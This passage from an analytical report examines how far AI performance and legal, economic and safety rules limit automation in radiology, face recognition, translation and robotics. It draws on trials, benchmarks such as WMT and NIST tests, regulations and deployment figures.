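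A newer Spanish trial tested whether radiologists could skip some scans. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compares two procedures on the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the software passed low-risk scans as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second procedure needed 63.6% less work and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also called back 14.8% more women, too many to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. Recalls rose with ordinary digital mammograms but not with tomosynthesis, which builds up an image of the breast in slices. Leaving some scans to the software therefore looks feasible, though in this trial the ordinary double reading could still catch cancers the software missed.

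### Why a doctor still reads the scan

The FDA had authorized 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, 1,094 of them in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Nearly all AI devices went through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. Very few of these programs are allowed to work without a doctor. Mousa explains that the FDA requires much more of an autonomous program, which must also recognize and refuse to read scans it can't handle, such as blurred ones or those from an unfamiliar machine.

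IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, met that standard, but its authorization is narrow. The patient must be an adult who has not already been diagnosed with such damage. The program needs two photographs of a set resolution, and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the images are poor. This legal barrier includes a technical requirement, which a reliable enough program can meet. Regulators aren't removing the barrier quickly, though. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that on April 1, 2026 the agency refused to exempt four types of radiology AI from review before sale, reasoning that one cleared product does not prove that a company can develop the next one properly.

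A program with FDA approval would still have to earn money. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurance is another obstacle. Mousa quotes policies that cover only readings a physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that a faulty program could harm many patients before anyone notices, more than a careless doctor would. The maker of IDx-DR addresses this problem by promising to compensate clinics for the program's errors if the clinics follow the conditions of use.

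Britain has a simpler rule. The NHS breast screening programme requires two human readers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that replacing the second reader with AI would cut reading time by 32%. Lifting the rule would not be enough, because the national software had no way to record an AI's result automatically and eight of the nine services they interviewed still ran the process on paper. Human checking can also cancel some of the benefit of AI. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested what happens when radiologists settle disagreements between a human reader and the AI. The radiologists dismissed many of the AI's false alarms, but also dismissed its alarms for some women who were later found to have cancer.

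Health system leaders disagree about how much would change without these rules. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge (Radiology Business, *CEO of America's largest public hospital system*). Jack Brunner, the radiology director for Los Angeles County's health department, called this unrealistic and unhelpful (AuntMinnie, *ARRS*). The Spanish trial gives Katz some support on low-risk mammograms, where the barrier looks mostly legal. Brunner has the better case for radiology as a whole, because most programs look for one finding in one type of scan, while a radiologist has to look for any abnormality.

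Newer models may weaken that argument. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes models that draft a whole report, which a radiologist then edits and signs. For each of the 50 conditions tested in the company's own study of about 237,000 scans, the models detected confirmed findings that the original reports had missed. The models are still experimental. In March 2026 the FDA gave one of them a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up its review but does not permit its sale.

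### More work for radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or ten years. The number of radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 7,469 open positions in May 2026 and an average salary of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. US government statisticians expect radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations (Eadicicco, 2026, *This job has become the ultimate case study*).

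This forecast about jobs was wrong, but that doesn't mean the software reads scans badly. An ageing population and wider health insurance would have increased demand for scans anyway, and payment rules require a physician to take part in every reading. Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that it took up 36% of radiologists' time, though the share may be higher for the many who now work from home. Faster reading can also create work. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, each radiologist read more scans, and doctors ordered so many more that the number per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. If a law let software sign reports alone, faster reading might no longer create work for people, because a hospital could order more scans without needing more radiologists.

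### Face recognition and the crowd

Face recognition can check whether a person matches one photograph, as at a passport gate, or compare a face with everyone in a database. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests programs at both tasks. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that in the passport-style test of March 2026, the program ranked 112th out of more than 350 missed 1.08% of true matches with the false match rate set at one in a million.

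For searches, NIST (2021) separates how often a program misses someone who is in the database from how often it wrongly names someone who isn't. Biometric Update reports that in an August 2025 test with a database of 1.6 million people, a program from the American company ROC failed to rank the right person first in just under "0.001 percent" of searches. That figure is probably a proportion of 0.001, or 0.1%, mislabelled as a percentage, since ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives 0.15% for one of the best programs a year earlier. Either rate is low, but the test used photographs from border lanes and kiosks, where people face the camera. It also assumed that an investigator would review the results, so it measures misses and not false alarms.

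False alarms matter more when police scan a crowd. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are wanted. The program detects 90% of wanted people and raises a false alarm for 1 in 10,000 of the others:

- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.0001, or about 10

The positive predictive value, or share of alerts that are correct, is 9/19, about 47%, so an officer who stops everyone the program flags will stop an innocent person slightly more than half the time. Perfect detection would raise the share of correct alerts only to 50%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 would raise it to 90%. With the original detection and false-alarm rates, if only one wanted person were in the crowd, about 8% of alerts would be correct.

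The false-alarm rate also rises with the length of the watchlist, because the program compares each passer-by with every face on it. With a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, a list of 100 people produces a false alarm for about 1 passer-by in 10,000, as in the example. A list of 10,000 people would produce one for about 1 in 100, or 1,000 false alarms in the same crowd. Police could set a stricter threshold, but they would miss more of the people they were looking for.

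The European Union's AI Act forbids police to identify people in public places in real time from their faces or other bodily features, with narrow exceptions. Police may use such identification to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must authorize each use, in advance unless the case is urgent. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, as has a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk, and the duties for such systems apply from December 2, 2027.

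Some objections to face recognition are performance-based and would fade if the system became better or cheaper. Others are principle-based and would remain however well it worked. The Act's preamble contains both. It warns that inaccurate identification can discriminate by ethnicity, sex or age, a problem that better programs could largely fix. It also warns that live identification makes people feel constantly watched and may discourage them from joining protests, a problem that greater accuracy makes worse.

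The ban follows the principle-based objection. It sets no error rate below which police may scan crowds freely, so scanning them with a program that never made a mistake would still be illegal outside the exceptions. The law does allow the same program to be used to check a traveller's face against a passport and, under conditions, to help police search recorded footage. EU lawmakers evidently object to routinely scanning crowds rather than to face recognition as such.

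The technical case for emotion recognition is weaker. The preamble questions its scientific basis because the way people show emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even in the same person over time. Better science might answer that objection, but the preamble also cites the unequal power between employers and workers. Even accurate software would let an employer monitor the feelings of people who cannot easily refuse.

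## Translation: blind ratings and the rules requiring a human

The law restricts translation much less than it restricts face recognition. Anyone may use a program to translate a letter or a web page, and the rules requiring a human translator mostly concern hospitals, courts and official paperwork. But it is harder to measure how well programs translate than how well they play chess, where each game has a result, or detect tumours, which a biopsy can confirm. A sentence can have many good translations, and two professionals may disagree about which is best.

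### How automatic metrics score a translation

The cheapest method compares a program's output with a reference, usually a translation made by a person. One common metric, chrF, counts the strings of up to six characters that the two texts share. If P is the average share of the output's strings that also occur in the reference, and R is the average share of the reference's strings that also occur in the output, the score is

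F = 5PR/(4P + R)

With P = 0.6 and R = 0.5, F is 1.5/2.9, or about 0.52. A good translation that uses different words from the reference gets a low score. Newer metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, or language models prompted to rate translations.

Developers can train a translation system to score well on automatic metrics. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the main yearly comparison of translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that one entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first on the automatic metrics for all but one language pair. Its developers had used similar metrics in training, and human raters usually placed it lower. For Egyptian Arabic, they gave it 3.2 points out of 100. Systems tended to answer in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead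 of Egyptian Arabic. Metrics that ignore the target language would probably miss this error.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in metrics used to pick the best of up to 26 machine translations of each document. Of the 198 translations the metrics picked for Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly all of them in fluent Russian.

### What the human raters do

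In the more reliable method, professionals or other bilingual raters mark each error without being told who or what produced the translation. Under one common scheme, a major error adds 5 points to the penalty and a minor one adds 1. Suppose a translated leaflet has one major error, a wrong drug dose, and three minor ones: a missing comma, a clumsy phrase and a wrong capital letter. Its penalty is 5 + 3 = 8. A leaflet with eight such minor errors would also get 8, although it would be much safer for a patient.

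WMT mostly uses a variant called Error Span Annotation, in which raters mark the errors in a passage and then score it from 0 to 100. The score depends heavily on how carefully they read. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), Popov, Negodin and colleagues had 13 professional translators re-mark English-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 round. The original raters had typically spent 34 seconds on a passage and found 0.65 errors in it. The professionals took more than six minutes and found 4.66. The human translation had the lowest penalty in the original ratings, but two programs did slightly better in the professionals' ratings. The professionals also scored accuracy and fluency separately, and the average of the two scores was 83.9 for both the human translation and the best program.

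Even trained raters disagree a lot. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's translation team asked ten professional annotators to score the same 651 translations between English and Chinese. The scores for a given translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points. When the task was in effect to pick the better of two translations, the average annotator agreed with the experts 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. A ranking therefore needs hundreds of ratings per system, which WMT collects, but a lead of two or three points can still depend on who did the rating.

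### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Raters had scored sentences one at a time, and the system's scores did not differ significantly from those of professional translators.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk re-examined the same translations later that year, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* Professional translators who judged accuracy on single sentences had no clear preference, but when they read whole articles they preferred the human version. A translated sentence can look fine alone and still give a person a different name from the one in the previous paragraph. A team led by Antonio Toral found that part of the Chinese test text was itself a translation from English, which made it easier to translate back. The human translators were still ahead on text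 originally written in Chinese.

Judging whole documents rather than separate passages seems to make less difference now. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that raters ranked ten systems in almost the same order either way. The systems may have become more consistent, or the raters may not be using the extra context.

### Which languages match the human translation

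The 2025 round of WMT had human translations for 15 language pairs. Programs beat them in nine pairs, tied in one (English to Korean) and lost in five. The table gives raters' average scores for the 13 pairs scored out of 100.

| Language pair | Human | Best program | Program's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 12.9 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 7.9 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 6.3 |
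| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 5.5 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 4.2 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 3.0 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 2.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2.3 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |

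The fifth loss was in Japanese to Chinese, where the human's average penalty was 3.5 points and the best program's was 4.4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best program or tied for best in 14 of the 16 language pairs that raters judged.

Some of these results are less reliable than others. One annotator did all the rating for Czech to German, and another did all of it for English to Czech. The largest lead is in Russian, where paid crowd workers spent about 68 seconds on a passage. Popov and colleagues had found, also in Russian, that slower readers reach different conclusions. The Serbian result has held up better. A researcher re-marked 40 documents and found that the original raters had marked correct passages as errors and missed non-existent words, but Gemini still came out ahead of the human. The human version had slightly more passages praised as idiomatic.

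A system that beats the human reference also doesn't necessarily match the best human translation. Tom Kocmi, one of the organizers, told Slator, a trade news site, that claims of parity are unreliable and that the translators work tired and under time pressure. They are also not allowed to start from a machine draft, though many professionals now do. Nobody revised their work as thoroughly as a publisher or a sworn translator would.

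For 2026, WMT (2026) announced side-by-side ratings, which make it easier to compare rival translations. Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the results from the released ratings and found that humans translating from scratch came first overall. The human passages averaged 83.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged nearly 83 across a wider set. But only six of the 16 language pairs they studied had any human version, and those six included Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where humans had already won the year before. So the 2026 result doesn't overturn the human losses of 2025. Machine output corrected by a person, a second kind of human entry, came eighth when the researchers averaged over passages and second when they averaged over documents.

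### Rare languages, long texts, style and speech

Languages with little training data remain the clearest technical barrier. In 2025, no translation into Maasai scored above 10, including the human one, and systems often answered in Swahili instead. The Maasai raters hardly agreed with one another, so the test may have failed. Icelandic is better evidence, because professional raters put the human translation almost ten points ahead.

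AI translation of less common languages is improving fast. Tencent's newest model scored 92 out of 100 on 64 such languages paired with Chinese, up from 64 for its predecessor, though the judges were language models. RWS's *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026) reports that translation quality for less common languages has roughly doubled across the models it tested. RWS sells translation services, and its test translates a sentence from English and back again, so it misses errors that cancel out. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 was the best translator overall but did worse than guessing on Fijian grammar. Translating less common languages can also cost more, because some models must process more than ten times as many units of text for a language such as Khmer as for English, and developers usually charge by the unit.

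Machine translation still makes errors in everyday use, even between common languages. In 5,000 samples from real use, 56% of the translations by Tencent's previous model had at least one accuracy problem, and 21% omitted or added something. The new model cut the rate of omissions and additions by 74%, to about 5.5%. That rate is good enough for reading the news, but a hospital sending out translated instructions would still want someone to check them.

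There is little evidence on very long texts. For the two language pairs scored by penalty points, WMT's raters saw at most 12 sentences of a document at a time, and for fiction they saw separate chunks. Such ratings cannot show whether a program keeps a character's voice consistent over 300 pages.

Fiction got the highest scores of any type of text in 2025, but that may not mean literary translation is nearly solved. The English test story came from an amateur fiction site, and the organizers had not selected it for difficulty as they had the news and speech. They also note that a rater who counts errors may give full marks to a correct translation that has lost the author's style. Popov and colleagues found that the best programs may already be more accurate than humans but are still less fluent. The translator Daniel Hahn illustrates what a translation can lose with the French question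 "T'es fatigué, toi?" It means "Are you tired?", but it also reveals that the person is male and, in the book Hahn was translating, that two characters have become closer. English has no equivalent of the informal "toi", so the translator has to decide whether to convey the change some other way.

Speech was the hardest category in 2025. The best English-to-Russian score was 77.0 for speech and 94.8 for fiction, probably because systems translated speech from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. In 2026, according to Kanojia and colleagues, human translators scored 83.4 on spoken clips and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored around 79, though on a larger set of clips. This gap may understate the difficulty of live interpreting, because the tests use recordings under a minute long and the system can process the whole clip before it answers. A live interpreter has to start before the speaker finishes.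 In German the main verb often comes at the end of the sentence, so a program must either guess the verb or wait for it and fall behind.

### Errors in clinics

Error rates for live AI interpreting in clinics and courts are scarce, and the best-known medical figures are for written text. In 2019 Elaine Khoong and colleagues ran 100 sets of emergency-room discharge instructions through Google Translate. It translated 92% of the sentences correctly into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Significant harm could have resulted from 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones. Translation programs have improved so much since then that these figures now mainly help explain why regulators worried.

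Human interpreters make mistakes too. In 2012, Glenn Flores and colleagues analysed recordings of visits to children's emergency departments. They found that 12% of professional interpreters' errors could have affected the patient's care, compared with 22% of errors by untrained interpreters, such as relatives. A clinic may have no professional available at night, so an AI interpreter that is worse than a professional could still be better than the alternative. Establishing that would require a trial that records errors in real consultations.

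### Rules that require a human

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in American health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under it requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. The decision did not cover the translation requirement, which was still in force at the end of 2025.

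This rule is mainly meant to prevent errors, since it covers text where a mistake would do the most damage and exempts routine text. But it sets no error rate below which a hospital may skip the review, so a human would have to check even a perfect program's translations.

Courts require interpreters to be skilled and to take personal responsibility for their translations. The federal Court Interpreters Act requires judges to use a certified interpreter if one is reasonably available, and otherwise a qualified one. The oral exam for certification measures accuracy, and a program might well pass it. But the Federal Rules of Evidence also require interpreters to swear or affirm that their translation will be true. Interpreters can be punished for lying under that oath, and lawyers can question them about disputed phrases. A program cannot take an oath, so even if it were more accurate, courts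 would need a different rule about who is responsible for its mistakes.

Sworn translation, common in continental Europe, relies almost entirely on making the translator accountable. A court or ministry authorizes a translator, who signs and stamps the translation of a document such as a birth certificate or contract to vouch that it is faithful. American immigration authorities are less strict and let any competent translator certify that a translation is complete and accurate, without an official licence. Neither system measures error rates for individual documents, and a translator can generally start from a machine draft. The rules therefore protect the translator's role in signing more than the work of translating. As programs improve, the translator's job may shrink to checking and signing, and the price may fall even if the rules never change.

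### Live translation on Apple's earphones

The European Union delayed one translation product, though it had no objection to machine translation. In September 2025 Apple released Live Translation, which lets people wearing certain AirPods earphones hear a translation of what someone says to them. Users in the EU whose Apple accounts were registered there could not get it. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to let rival products work with their systems. Apple said its engineers needed more time to open the feature to other companies' devices without exposing private conversations, which it processes on the user's phone.

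The European Commission, which enforces the Act, replied that nothing in it requires a company to lower its privacy or security standards, and accused Apple of having contested the law from the start. The two accounts are compatible, because the law created extra work and Apple chose to finish that work before releasing the feature rather than release it and argue about compliance. Apple released the feature in the EU in December 2025, about three months late.

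The barrier was legal, since Apple was already selling the feature elsewhere, though those sales are little evidence of how accurately it translates. The delay ended within months, without anyone having to repeal a rule or prove a lower error rate. It was brief compared with the Section 1557 rule, and it would have been a mistake to take it as evidence of European hostility to AI translation.

### Use without permission, and resistance to it

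Most translation needs no approval, and companies have adopted machine translation quickly. Reddit credited it with record growth in international users, according to Machine Translate's *The machine translation newsletter* (2026). A forum comment translated with a few mistakes is still useful to someone who could not otherwise read it, so neither error rates nor the law prevents this use.

AI translation of books meets more resistance. In 2025 GlobeScribe.ai, a British company, offered to translate novels by AI for $100 each. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes Victoria Livingstone, a former proofreader of translations, who expects such books to lose style and nuance. She recalls an American advertisement that compared water pollution to rubber duckies. Her Mexican colleague found the literal Spanish translation bizarre, so they used the general word for toys instead. ChatGPT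 gave the literal version, although it correctly translated an insurance acronym that Google Translate had once turned into "asthma of the hip".

Her objection is largely about performance, and better programs could resolve it. Audiences often complain about performance too. In July 2025 viewers of the anime service Crunchyroll protested after finding the words "ChatGPT said" in German subtitles, and the company blamed an outside supplier for using AI in breach of its contract. Translators also object to losing work, a problem that better software makes worse. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of the translators who responded said they had already lost work to generative AI.

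## Robot control: demonstrations, laboratory success rates and early use

Factories have used robot arms for decades to repeat one programmed motion on parts that always arrive in the same place. Developers now want robots that can handle unfamiliar objects in rooms not arranged for them. A robot that drops a glass cannot undo the mistake, whereas a person can correct a bad translation before anyone relies on it.

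### From camera images to movements

Most recent attempts use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, which can recognize a fridge, and train it further on robot data. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model from the American company Physical Intelligence that controls a robot in a loop:

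1. The model takes in up to four camera views, a few earlier frames from those cameras and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A second network breaks the instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", into smaller steps, such as "open the fridge door". A third can generate a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
3. One part of the model starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into the next 50 movement commands, which cover one second on most of the robots.
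4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then computes a new set from fresh images.

The model learns these movements largely by imitation. In a typical demonstration, a person controls the robot's arms remotely while a computer records the images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network so that it is more likely to produce the recorded movements when given the same images and instruction.

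The web has plenty of text but very few recordings of this kind, so companies have to make their own. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement, which one person working full-time would need about 50 years to record. Ai and colleagues added videos of people doing chores and recordings of robots' own attempts, including failures. To keep the model from copying the mistakes, they labelled the attempts by speed, quality and whether the robot had made a mistake. When they use the model, they prompt it for the highest quality and no mistakes.

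### What remote operation can hide

The remote-control equipment used to record training data can also make a robot look more capable than it is. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people helped control them remotely. This shows that the motors and hands are good enough for the task, but it does not show whether the software could do it alone.

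Some robots work by themselves until they get stuck, and then a person takes over. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot at a dry cleaner's ran without help 92% of the time. A person therefore controlled it for almost five minutes of every hour, and somebody had to be available for the other 55. One operator could in theory look after about 12 such robots, if no two ever needed help at the same time. Another customer of Physical Intelligence praised a newer model for reducing fatigue among its "remote intervention team", so people were still stepping in there too.

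Videos can also mislead about speed. A clip of an autonomous wheel loader in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) plays at twice the real speed, which the company discloses.

### Why small errors ruin long tasks

Tidying a kitchen takes many steps, and one failure can spoil the whole job. If a robot has a 95% chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing a 20-step task is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

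| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To finish a 20-step task 90% of the time, a robot must succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. If a robot has a 95% chance of success at each step and can retry each failed step once with the same chance, its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and it finishes the 20-step task 95% of the time. But the robot has to notice the failure and be able to reverse it, which it can't do if it has dropped an egg, for example. Retrying also helps little if the robot failed because it cannot grip that kind of handle at all.

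A score that gives credit for partial progress can look much better than the completion rate. If clearing a table has three steps, each worth a third of a point, a robot that always does only two of them scores 67% without ever clearing the table. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark from a developer of robot models, the model DreamZero scored 34.21 out of 100 for progress under familiar conditions but completed only 4.85% of the tasks.

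### Familiar and unfamiliar settings

Physical Intelligence acknowledges that even impressive robot demonstrations are typically designed for one environment, often with training data from the same room or a very similar one. Results can be good under such conditions. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model succeeded 79% of the time on average across six difficult tasks, after training on thousands of demonstrations of each, and packed a lunch box successfully every time.

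Changing the objects, the room or the task in a test gives researchers a better idea of how a robot would perform in a stranger's home. Three recent papers report results for both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested the VLAct model on real robot arms. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) is a low-cost benchmark that other laboratories can reproduce. It uses real robots inside a light box. Its figures below are for ACT, a small, older model used as a baseline, so newer models may do much better. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on simulated tasks.

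| Test | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| VLAct, real robot (*Beyond Data Scaling*) | 92.5% on short tasks | 82.5% on long tasks with new objects, counting partial progress |
| ACT, real robot (*VLA-REPLICA*) | 18% | 8% |
| π0.5, simulation (*Embodied Interpretability*) | 0% to 100%, depending on the task | 24% on average |

The rows are not comparable because the tasks differ so much. Even within one test, π0.5 always took the meat off a grill but never fitted a part onto a square peg. Most of these tests are also small. VLAct had ten trials per task, and nine successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%.

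More training data has not yet closed the gap. Xiaomi's model, trained on 100,000 hours of data, set a record on RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated kitchen tasks, with a success rate of 57.4%. In real homes that were new to it, π0.5 succeeded at 50% to 80% of tasks such as cleaning a kitchen, according to TBPN's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), a summary of an interview with two of Physical Intelligence's founders. The founders wanted a success rate of 98% to 99% before selling to consumers.

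The company's newer model, π0.7, clearly outperformed its earlier ones when Ai and colleagues gave it sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. People with an average of 375 hours' experience operating robots remotely did about as well on their first attempts with the same arms.

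It is harder to tell how unfamiliar the tasks were. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking the model to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot did part of the job and got much further when a person talked it through each step. The company later searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related outside data. An article on BusinessGhana reports that in an early version of the experiment, the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after researchers spent half an hour rewording the instructions. So the model could already make the movements, much as some language models could solve ARC-AGI-3 games once they had the right harness. But the owner of a household robot would not want to spend half an hour rewording instructions for each new chore.

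Nearly all of these figures come from the models' own developers. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) points out that the lack of widely accepted benchmarks makes Physical Intelligence's claims hard to check. *RoboArena* (2025) partly addresses this problem by having evaluators in different places run two models on tasks they choose and report which did better. This makes it harder to tune a model to the test. But a ranking shows only which model is better, and even the best may be too unreliable to use.

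### Why athletic robots can't necessarily do housework

Robots have improved faster at sport. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. In 2026 Sony's robot Ace won three of five matches against elite players, though it lost to professionals. Six of the 21 humanoid robots that started a half marathon in Beijing in April 2025 finished, and the fastest took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later the winning robot took about 50 minutes, faster than any human has run the distance.

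Running is one movement repeated thousands of times. It mostly involves the robot's own body and firm ground, which engineers can simulate well, so a robot can practise in simulation much as a chess program does. Table tennis uses a ball of standard size and weight. Cloth, food and half-open packages are much harder to simulate because they bend and slip, and a robot handling them has to deal with thousands of different objects.

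Mistakes also matter less in sport than in housework. A table tennis player can lose four points in ten and still win most matches, but nobody would keep a robot that dropped four plates in ten. The running and table tennis results are good evidence that motors, balance and reaction times have improved, but they are little help in judging whether a robot can empty a dishwasher.

### What humanoid robots do at work

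Humanoid robots have two arms and a roughly human upper body, and some have wheels instead of legs. The best-documented commercial use is at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. Digit, a walking robot made by Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) there since 2024. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), this is the only publicly recorded deployment for which a customer has confirmed a count of the work done.

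The table adds figures from Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics* and from the Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT (2026).

| Site | Robots | Reported work | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GXO warehouse, Georgia | 3 Digits | Over 100,000 totes since 2024 | Agility and GXO |
| Schaeffler factories, United States | 3 or 8 Digits | No figures | Schaeffler gives 3, Agility gives 8 |
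| Toyota factory, Canada | 7 Digits under contract, 3 of them arriving in April 2026 | No figures | Press reports |
| Siemens factory, Germany (trial) | HMND 01, on wheels | 60 containers an hour, over 90% success | Siemens and the maker, Humanoid |
| Joyson car-parts factory, China | AGIBOT G2 | One part every 12.97 seconds, over 99% success | AGIBOT |

The GXO total of 100,000 totes averages only 200 a day for the whole site, assuming two years of 250 working days. At the rate in the Siemens trial, one robot could move that many in less than three and a half hours. The real total may be higher, but neither company has published the hours worked or the number of totes moved per hour. Agility reports about 98% accuracy "while on-task", which presumably excludes time when the robot was stopped or waiting for help.

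Success rates above 90% can still mean frequent interruptions. At 60 containers an hour, a 90% success rate means six failures an hour. A G2 robot working at the reported pace would handle about 278 parts an hour, so even at 99% it would fail almost three times an hour. But the G2 may be much more reliable than that. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour trial, apparently of the same work, in which a G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error. That result would be unlikely if the true failure rate were more than about 1 in 760. This is good evidence that a humanoid can do one narrow factory task reliably when the parts and workstation stay the same.

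Orders and production figures are weaker evidence of useful work. AGIBOT had built 10,000 humanoids by March 2026, but many of them guide visitors round showrooms or work in shops, hotels and schools. The founder of LinkerBot, another robotics company, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working and most of the rest had been bought for entertainment. An HSBC analyst estimates that factories account for about half of Chinese demand.

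Western companies have announced much larger plans. GXO may take up to 1,000 Apollo robots from Apptronik over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The company Humanoid plans to deploy 1,000 to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants by 2032, starting with box handling and tests at two German sites, according to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026).

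For now, the businesses earn very little. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362. Physical Intelligence still had no revenue in October 2026, when investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). GXO's chief executive said his company had not yet made a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years. Much of this economic barrier comes from the technical one, since a robot that needs frequent help saves little labour.

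### Safety standards for robots that can fall over

A factory robot usually becomes safe when someone cuts its power, but a walking robot needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Most existing standards were written for robots that are fixed in place or stable when they stand still, according to a report by the engineering association IEEE (2025). BSI, the British standards body, says that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and that the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around.

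The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for self-balancing industrial robots. It was still a committee draft in 2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the standard should appear around mid-2028. It will cover only workplaces closed to the public. Household robots come under other standards, so this one will not address the risk of a walking robot falling on a child at home.

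ISO standards are voluntary, so the lack of one for walking robots does not ban their use, but it makes it harder for a factory to show insurers and inspectors that the robots are safe. Robots with a stable wheeled base, such as the one at Siemens, avoid part of this problem. A finished standard would help the makers of walking robots, but the main obstacle in homes and most factory jobs would still be the robots' limited ability to handle objects.

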